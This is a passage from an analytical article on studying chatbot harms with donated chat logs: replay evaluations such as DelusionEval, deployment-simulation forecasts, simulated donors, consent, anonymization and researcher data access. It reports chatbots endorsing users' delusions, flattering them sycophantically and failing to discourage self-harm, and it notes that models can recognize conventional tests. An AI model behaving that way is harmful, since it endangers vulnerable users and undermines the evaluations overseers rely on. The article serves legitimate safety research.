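These people's conversations were much longer than twenty messages, so Moore and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation placed before each window. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

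Both figures cover every reply in windows where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, so some of the "failures" may be reasonable replies to messages about something else. The two figures also seem to come from different sets of windows. The 30.0% matches GPT-5.4's result on all 40 self-harm windows, but the 41.1% can only include windows with 350 earlier messages available. Those longer conversations may have been more difficult. The researchers ran the comparison on a fixed set of windows for delusional behavior and for discouraging violence, but they don't present one for self-harm.

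They also used a regression to separate the length of the history from its content:

chance that a reply matches the code = α + β₁ × (extra messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier chatbot messages with the same code / 0.1) + error

Here β₁ is the change for every 100 extra messages, with the share of earlier chatbot messages carrying that code held constant. It was about +6 percentage points for relationship behavior, +4 for delusional behavior and −4 for discouraging harm, with no clear change for sycophancy or facilitating harm. Length therefore seems to matter even when the earlier replies contain no more of the behavior, at least for GPT-5.4.

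Other models may respond differently. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested five models with an invented user who showed signs of delusion. 404 Media reports that the safer models became more cautious as the chats went on. The study didn't include GPT-5.4 and used only one invented user, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A safety test of a few messages could still overrate one model and underrate another.

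### Why did GPT-4o do better the second time?

Delusional behavior appeared in 50.3% of the replies when GPT-4o was rerun, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. The rerun should have roughly reproduced the original transcripts, because GPT-4o wrote most of them.

One explanation is how the researchers chose the windows. Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has a 50% chance of endorsing a delusion, and researchers keep only windows where at least eight out of ten replies do so. The original replies in those windows would average 82%, and a rerun would average about 50%. That difference is close to the real gap, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

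Real replies are less random than coin tosses. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence on what it wrote next, and the replay keeps those messages. The replay should therefore repeat much of the original behavior, so selection would explain less of the gap than in the example.

The other explanation is that the rerun lacked the original chatbot's memory of other conversations and its ChatGPT system prompt, and included at most 20 messages of history. It also used OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while participants may have talked to other versions. About a quarter of the original windows came from an unknown model, and 8% came from GPT-5.

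Tests by Kirgis and colleagues weaken the case that the missing system prompt made the rerun look better than the original. They found that GPT-4o behaved worse outside the app than in it, so we would expect the rerun to look worse. Their tests didn't cover memory, though.

The researchers chose the windows for discouraging harm because the original chatbot behaved well in them. If selection explains the gap, the rerun should look worse on these windows, whereas a safer rerun should look better. GPT-4o discouraged harm slightly less often in the rerun, in about 22% of replies compared with 25%. This fits selection better, but the evidence is weak because the 60 windows come from only six people and the decline was entirely in replies about violence.

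Selection must account for some of the gap, probably a good deal of it, but nobody has measured how much. Researchers could measure this by rerunning GPT-4o on random windows from the same logs, since selection couldn't explain any gap that remained. Until then, the 50% from the GPT-4o rerun is a better comparison for GPT-5.4's 16% than the 86% in the original transcripts. Moore and colleagues warn that DelusionEval may underestimate how often real products behave this way.

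### Replaying a random sample

OpenAI has tried random sampling with its own logs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues picked user messages at random from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations whose users had allowed this use of their data. They had an unreleased model answer the messages and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave. After the model's release, they compared the forecasts with real conversations.

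OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for 20 categories of behavior, including emotional reliance and self-harm but not manipulation or sycophancy. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least that factor, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. Overall, though, they were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

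The largest error was a factor of 21, for a misuse of the browser tool. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, partly by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which nobody had selected for bad replies. The GPT-4o gap is a factor of 1.7, so a difference in setup could plausibly account for part of it.

Replays seem hard to recognize as tests. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. DelusionEval may be easier to recognize, because its anonymization sometimes gave people in casual chats full names and professional titles.

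Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and found that its estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates. But most WildChat conversations are too short to replace donated logs for studying long relationships.

### The user never answers the new model

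Suppose GPT-4o told a user that their formula would change the world, and the user thanked it. In the replay, GPT-5.4 says the formula doesn't work. The user's next message still thanks the chatbot for its praise, because the user was replying to GPT-4o. The replay therefore can't show whether the user would have accepted the correction, argued or left.

Replaying a log can make a model look worse than it is, since a chatbot that had been honest from the start might never have reached that point in the conversation. It can also make a model look better than it is. If GPT-5.4 endorses a delusion once, the replay removes that reply, so it can't influence the next one as it would in a real conversation.

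*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in practical tasks, such as planning a spreadsheet that keeps getting more complicated. Replacing a live simulated user with a conversation recorded from another model often changed whether the tested model passed. A replay score therefore depends partly on which chatbot wrote the original replies. Williams and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns when estimating rates across ordinary ChatGPT use. That result is weak evidence about people in delusional spirals, where each side may be pushing the other further.

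*Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) describes how Anthropic had newer Claude models continue conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. Anthropic deliberately kept the old replies to test whether a new model could recover from an earlier model's mistakes. In conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

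The results for sycophancy were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't limited this set to conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. That makes the 10% hard to interpret but doesn't obviously explain why Haiku did so much better. Anthropic says it trained Haiku to push back more, sometimes to a degree users could find excessive.

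With simulated users, the same three models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. Opus 4.5 therefore did very well in this kind of test but poorly in the other. A model can be good at avoiding flattery in a new conversation and still go along with flattery already present in an existing one.

Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. In that comparison, the new model also continued conversations containing Claude's earlier sycophantic replies, according to Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*.

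### Simulated users built from donors' histories

Researchers can also use donated logs to build simulated users who can answer the new model. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) did this with histories of at least six months from each of 22 people recruited through Prolific.

A language model sorted each donor's conversations by topic, extracted facts about the person and arranged them into stages. The researchers added the donor's speech patterns, then varied the persona's tone and knowledge of health to make 72 versions of each donor, or 1,584 personas. They ran each persona through three kinds of crisis, each with three versions of what happened, for a total of 14,256 simulations. All of these were based on the same 22 people.

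In each simulation, one model played the donor through 60 sessions with an assistant that had memory of earlier sessions. DelusionEval doesn't test memory across sessions. In all but the control runs, a scripted crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety began halfway through. In some runs, the simulated donor mentioned the crisis again later.

The assistant rarely gave advice that the study's clinical guidelines counted as unproductive, but after a crisis, 7.4% of its recommendations came before the user was ready for them, compared with 2.3% in calm parts of the same conversations. When the user didn't return to the crisis, the assistant's responses lacked support that clinicians expected. This happened in 59% to 83% of sessions, depending on the type of crisis, and follow-up was among the most common omissions. A test for harmful sentences would miss both the premature recommendations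 and the missing support.

The study's method could be used to measure manipulation, though the study itself didn't do this. Researchers could give a companion chatbot a memory of months of conversations with a lonely user, have that user say goodbye, and see whether the chatbot uses that memory to get the user to stay.

We can be less certain that the simulated donors behave like the real ones. Reviewers who didn't know which messages were real judged 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the donors' own messages faithful to the persona. This shows that the simulated messages fit the personas, but not that the donors would have reacted to the assistant in the same way. The donors' logs provide the least evidence about the crises, the most important part of the simulation, because the crises came from scripts.

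Simulated users are also more easily satisfied than real ones, as Liu and colleagues found, so a simulated donor might accept a correction that the real donor would have rejected.

Researchers could use donated logs to check for this. They could build a simulated user from the first half of a donor's history, have it answer the chatbot's messages in the second half, and compare its answers with the donor's real replies. The most useful comparisons would be where the chatbot disagreed with the donor, but logs from delusional spirals may contain few such points.

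## What does consent cover, and can a chat log be made anonymous?

Someone who donates a chat log may not expect researchers to use it to build a simulated version of them. In the United States, a university's ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), normally has to approve a study like this before it starts, and it checks that participants will know what they are agreeing to. Chat logs make consent difficult because donors don't remember everything in them, and the logs also describe other people who never agreed to take part.

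### Donors, children and the dead

Informed consent is easiest to obtain from a healthy adult, but even their consent may not be well informed. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026) reports a survey of 157 American adults, of whom 39.2% were unfamiliar with how research studies handle data and only 7.2% were very familiar with it. Donors also forget what they have written. Someone who uploads three years of conversations in ten minutes hasn't reread them, and may include an old confession without realizing it.

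It is harder to be sure of consent from donors who may still be unwell. Moore and colleagues recruited people who said chatbot use had harmed them, and a person who still believes they made a great discovery might donate a log to publicize it, then regret this after recovering. The researchers had IRB approval and trained everyone on the project in research ethics, but their ethics statement doesn't mention checking whether participants were well enough to consent. Turning away everyone who might be unwell would exclude many of the people the study was about. It might be better to wait before analyzing a log and then ask the donor again. The University of Sydney's project waits at least four weeks before analysis.

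Researchers mostly avoid the problem of getting consent for minors by recruiting only adults. The main Replika and Character.AI donation studies did this, as did Alzughbi and colleagues, whose IRB required it. US rules normally require a parent's permission for research with a child, and the child's agreement if the child is old enough. The parent may want to read the log before giving permission. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had turned to chatbots when upset had told nobody, so asking a parent for permission could reveal that the child had done this.

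Families can also donate the logs of relatives who have died, and Moore and colleagues accepted logs from family members. US rules on human research and the GDPR protect only living people, although EU countries can add protections for the dead. The law therefore leaves much of the decision to relatives, who may be the people the user was hiding things from. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her parents. Chatbot companies could let users choose in their settings whether researchers may have their logs after they die.

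### Partners, friends and people who post

Researchers at New York University's CSMaP argue in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming* that chatbot logs avoid a privacy problem with donated social media feeds, which contain other people's posts. They write that generative AI has no such social component, and they point out that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of what ChatGPT writes for them.

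A user's consent doesn't seem to cover the privacy of other people in a chat log, even if the user owns the text. Users often write about other people. One man in the logs that Nguyen and colleagues studied told Replika that his wife had cheated on him. A user might also paste in a partner's messages and ask whether the partner is lying. The partner hasn't consented, and researchers who asked the partner for permission would reveal what the user had told the chatbot.

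Researchers can usually remove these details without losing much. To judge whether a chatbot discouraged someone from seeing a friend, a reader needs to know that the person was a friend, but not the friend's name or employer. But the details have to be removed early, ideally before the research team reads the log.

Researchers who study public posts often don't ask the people who wrote them for consent. US rules exempt much research on information that is already public, so IRBs may not require it. But people can make a conversation public without realizing it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers discovered in August 2025 that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared. Anyone could find them through a search, and some contained passport numbers, medical records or employment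 histories.

Those users had created a share link, but many probably meant it for one person. Deleting the link later wouldn't remove copies already saved elsewhere, such as in the Internet Archive. Tran and colleagues report that ShareGPT's creators withdrew that earlier collection of shared conversations because it contained social security numbers and other personal information. Counting topics across thousands of shared conversations doesn't expose any individual, but quoting one conversation at length could expose the person who wrote it, even if the link still works.

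### Using a log for something new

Hwang and colleagues collected Replika and Character.AI chats mainly to verify that people used these products. Nguyen and colleagues later searched the same chats for signs of overreliance. The original IRB protocol allowed further analysis and the publication of excerpts, but Nguyen and colleagues say that consent doesn't remove researchers' ethical responsibility. People who uploaded a chat to prove they used Replika probably didn't expect researchers to judge whether they relied on it too much.

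Moore and colleagues also repurposed the logs of people who reported harm, turning parts of the logs into DelusionEval. Donors may well approve, since many took part to prevent harm to others. But a donor can't easily withdraw once outsiders have copies.

### What users say they would accept

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used ChatGPT. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. Each person also read 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations.

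The scenarios varied at random in seven features, including who received the conversations, why, and with what safeguards. Participants rated each use from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them. The averages were 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The table shows how the ratings changed when a scenario lacked a safeguard.

| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
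|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the user about the collection, instead of asking for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| Somebody tells the user but doesn't ask for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| The conversations aren't anonymized | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
| Personal information stays in | −2.03 | +2.33 |

The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference to people's ratings. People didn't rate a university researcher as a more appropriate recipient than an insurance company, or studying AI's risks as a better purpose than personalized advertising. This should worry academics who expect users to trust them because they are academics.

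The safeguards also had small effects. When a hospital received the conversations to improve users' experience of AI, the predicted appropriateness rating was 41.4 with all the safeguards in place and 33.8 with none, both below the midpoint of 50. Participants may have stopped noticing the details after reading a dozen similar paragraphs, which would make every effect look smaller.

The published estimates for the recipient's location also can't be right. The appropriateness figures for China and the EU match those for a big technology company and a university computer scientist to two decimal places, so somebody probably copied them by mistake.

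Alzughbi and colleagues asked more directly about taking part in research. Each of their 157 participants read 12 study descriptions from a pool of 864. In each study, they would talk to a chatbot about either movies or medical advice. The descriptions varied in how the researchers would store, share and protect the conversations. Participants said they would take part in 61.4% of the studies.

Anonymization had by far the largest effect on people's willingness to take part. They were least willing if the researchers would link the conversation to their name and email address, more willing if the data would be partially anonymized, and most willing if it would be fully anonymized. Compared with keeping the data for two months, keeping it indefinitely made people less willing, but keeping it for four years made no detectable difference.

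Participants were more willing if researchers promised to tell them about later uses of their data. Promising to let them refuse those uses had no detectable further effect on average. Tran and colleagues similarly found almost no difference between telling people about the collection and asking for their consent. Secrecy may bother people more than the lack of a veto, but both surveys could have missed a small difference.

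Allowing other researchers and industry partners to reuse the data made people less willing to take part if the data would be identifiable or only partially anonymized, but more willing if it would be fully anonymized. Alzughbi and colleagues write in their abstract that broader access reduced willingness to take part, but they found no significant overall effect in their main analysis.

These people were considering hypothetical studies that would record a new conversation. Asking for real past conversations is a bigger request. Only 21% of the Character.AI users who completed Zhang and colleagues' survey shared their logs for a $20 bonus.

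The survey described full anonymization as meaning that nobody could trace the interaction back to the respondent. Researchers can't honestly promise that in a consent form for a long log. They can usually offer only what the survey called partial anonymization, where "certain aspects of your interaction may still reveal your identity."

### Taking the names out

For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues used a program called Presidio to find identifying details in the logs, such as names, and another called Faker to replace them with invented ones. Eight researchers then read the excerpts they were considering and removed or changed any identifying details the software had missed.

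The researchers de-identified excerpts of up to 20 messages. They also tested GPT-5.4 with hundreds of earlier messages added, but didn't release those longer versions because they judged reliable de-identification infeasible at that length. One obvious obstacle is the amount of reading, since the test excerpts contain 12,591 messages, counting repeats, and the full logs contain about 31 times as many.

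The risk of missing an identifying detail also grows with the number of details in the log. If the software and the reviewers together catch 99% of them, they have about a 3% chance of missing at least one in an excerpt that contains three (1 − 0.99³). In a full log with 2,000, they would miss about 20, and the chance of catching every one would be practically zero.

Even removing every name wouldn't make a chat log anonymous. Suppose a user mentions in March that she is a dental hygienist, complains in June about roadworks in her town, and asks in September about her Crohn's disease. The town has 40,000 people, 20 of whom are dental hygienists. If about 1 person in 200 has Crohn's disease, the chance that none of the other 19 hygienists has it is 0.995¹⁹, or about 91%. Anyone who knows those three facts about her could be fairly sure the log is hers and read everything else she told the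 chatbot.

None of the three messages identifies her by itself, so a reviewer who sees only one may leave it unchanged. The researchers could describe her as a health worker with a chronic illness, a description that might fit a few hundred people in the town. But if she had asked whether to stop taking her medication, a reader might need to know which illness she has to judge how dangerous the chatbot's answer was.

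Searching years of conversation for clues like these was laborious until recently, but language models make it much easier. The model that labeled 391,562 messages for Moore and colleagues could probably also have listed every mention of a workplace, a street or a diagnosis. Before sharing logs, researchers could run such a search on their own collection, with the donors' permission, and count how many people it helped them identify.

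News coverage can also help readers identify participants. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants have appeared in prominent news stories, and the study summarizes what happened to each participant. A reader who has seen the coverage might recognize someone from the summary alone. Participants who chose to speak publicly may not mind being recognized, but they may have told reporters much less than their logs contain.

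### Limiting who can read the text

Since removing names isn't enough, researchers also limit who sees the original wording. Nguyen and colleagues lightly paraphrased every passage they quoted, while Moore and colleagues printed some of their participants' messages word for word. Paraphrasing matters most for public posts, because anyone can paste an exact sentence into a search engine and may find its author. But it can also hide wording that readers need to judge manipulation. For example, "You're leaving already?" and "Do you have to go?" mean nearly the same thing, but the first sounds more like a reproach.

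Nguyen and colleagues also ran all their language models on their own computers, so they sent no conversations to an outside company. They used openly available models from the Gemma, Kimi and GLM families, which could detect most of the signs of overreliance they were looking for. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details and then used Google's Gemini to annotate the conversations. Most of the conversations they could trace to a model came from ChatGPT, so OpenAI already had them, but Google probably didn't. A consent form should say which companies will receive the text, even if some donors wouldn't care.

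Researchers can also publish the labels without the messages. Moore and colleagues released their annotator's labels and said they wouldn't release the full logs. Other researchers can use the labels to check the study's counts or test whether romantic messages tend to appear in longer conversations, but they can't check whether a message labeled as romantic really was.

For that they need some of the text, and the DelusionEval paper is unclear about whether they can get it. Moore and colleagues write in one place that the test data are available online, in another that they release "evaluation code but not evaluation data," and in a third that they release reviewed excerpts under an agreement. The dataset's page confirms the third version, offering 725 excerpts to people who accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026).

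The agreement, dated 4 August 2026, allows only noncommercial research. Researchers must not try to identify or contact participants, pass the data on, or combine it with other information in a way that could help identify someone. They also can't publish excerpts that would make identification much easier. If researchers break these rules, Stanford can end their access immediately, and they must then destroy their copies. The agreement has no procedure for a donor who wants to withdraw.

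These terms seem reasonable for such sensitive material, though they rely on people keeping their word. They also forbid any technique for undoing the anonymization, which would apparently stop an outside expert from testing how well it works. The agreement forbids passing data to third parties, but it's unclear from the text how this applies to sending excerpts to a company's model, which is how researchers normally test commercial chatbots. Stanford could fix both problems by adding conditional exceptions.

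### Proposals for larger collections

In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the American civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) proposes that AI companies add an option called "Share your data with researchers." Companies could also let approved researchers' software fetch a user's history with that user's permission. Nicholas also wants lawmakers to protect researchers who build their own donation tools, such as browser extensions, because the threat of a lawsuit can end a project even if the company would lose in court.

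CSMaP's researchers argue in Tech Policy Press that making donation easier would improve the sample, because fewer people take part when they have to install an extension or download a file. They add that companies might benefit too, because testers who try to make chatbots misbehave mostly produce examples of failure, and data from ordinary users would put those failures in context.

The drawback of a donation button is that people can press it without thinking. Nicholas warns that users may share more than they want to if they can't control what a download includes, and that dishonest people could pose as researchers. A good donation button would therefore need to slow users down, for example by showing them a searchable list of the conversations and giving them a few days to cancel.

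The Center for Humane Technology looks to medicine for models of data sharing. UK Biobank follows half a million volunteers, and approved researchers anywhere in the world can study their data. The European Genome-phenome Archive holds genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies and releases it only under strict consent terms, much as Stanford does with DelusionEval. In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send in questions and receive only the answers.

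A system like Sentinel would suit company-held logs. A researcher could submit a codebook, and each company would run it on its own conversations and return the counts. But counts can still expose people. If someone asks how many dental hygienists in a certain town have mentioned Crohn's disease to a chatbot, and the answer is 1, they learn a lot about a particular person.

One protection that Nicholas mentions is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. The aim is that including or leaving out any one person should barely change the result. If D and D′ are two collections that differ by one person, and S is any set of possible answers, the rule is:

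P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise. To count people, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution (a curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the count will be off by 2 on average. An error that size matters little for a count of 10,000 but makes it hard to tell 0 from 1.

Counting messages is harder, because one person can contribute so many. One log in Moore and colleagues' study contains 121,415 messages from both sides. Hiding whether that person was in the collection could take more than 100,000 times as much noise, unless the researchers capped the messages counted per person, which would remove much of the information about the heaviest users.

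A system that returns only counts also prevents researchers from reading the messages. For some codes, people confirmed only 3 of 10 sampled messages that Moore and colleagues' annotator had flagged, which a total would not have revealed. Companies would also need to let vetted researchers read a random sample of flagged messages, perhaps on a secure computer that doesn't allow copying.

The Center for Humane Technology would also like researchers to follow anonymized users across sessions and link their conversations to demographics, health and loneliness scores. This would help answer many of the questions that researchers can't answer from logs alone. But each added fact makes a person easier to identify, so the linked data would need tighter controls than the logs alone.

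### Does EU law now give researchers access?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online services to give researchers access to data. When CSMaP's researchers made their case in 2023, no generative AI company had enough users to qualify. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had a reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

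Under Article 40 of the Act, approved researchers can request data from a designated service to study certain risks to the public in the EU, including serious harm to mental well-being. A national regulator checks the application and passes it to the company. This could in principle cover a study of how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users. The company could object on grounds such as security or trade secrets, but not just because the results might embarrass it.

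It's much less clear that researchers will get to read conversations. Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for services where people post publicly or search for information, and people have a stronger claim to confidentiality in private chats. A regulator might approve counts or a small de-identified sample but refuse full logs. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT.

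The designation doesn't cover Replika or Character.AI, where emotional manipulation may be a greater concern. But the Commission also designated Reddit that day, and the Act requires designated services to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. This may make it easier to study the companion chatbot screenshots people post on Reddit.

### Money from the companies under study

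Researchers who apply under Article 40 must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Many who study donated logs take money or services from AI companies. Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI for their study of the 19 logs, along with free use of OpenAI's and Google's models. They also had support for DelusionEval from an OpenAI grant program on mental health and a Google academic program. They disclose all of this and note that funding doesn't mean the companies endorse the results.

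There's little sign that the funders got favorable results. OpenAI helped pay for a test in which one of its models graded the answers and another did well, but some older OpenAI models did much worse, and so did one of Google's. The first study also reports at length on the harm that people suffered while using ChatGPT.

Outsiders can check the grading more easily than the researchers' motives. Someone with no company funding could get the DelusionEval excerpts from Stanford and regrade the models' answers with a different judge. This makes the excerpts more useful to outsiders than the labels alone, but sharing them carries some risk for the 18 people whose conversations they contain.

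Funding could also influence which studies researchers never attempt, and that is much harder to detect. Public or charitable money would reduce this pressure, although charities can have interests too. Moore also had a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI.

The Center for Humane Technology argues that leaving the data entirely to AI companies is riskier than sharing it with safeguards. This argument is much more persuasive for a small, reviewed sample than for full published logs, since the company already holds the conversations and a few vetted readers add little risk, whereas nobody can recall published logs if the anonymization fails. Researchers still need long histories to study relationships that last months, so they should read them in a secure setting, and donors should know beforehand that someone might still recognize them.
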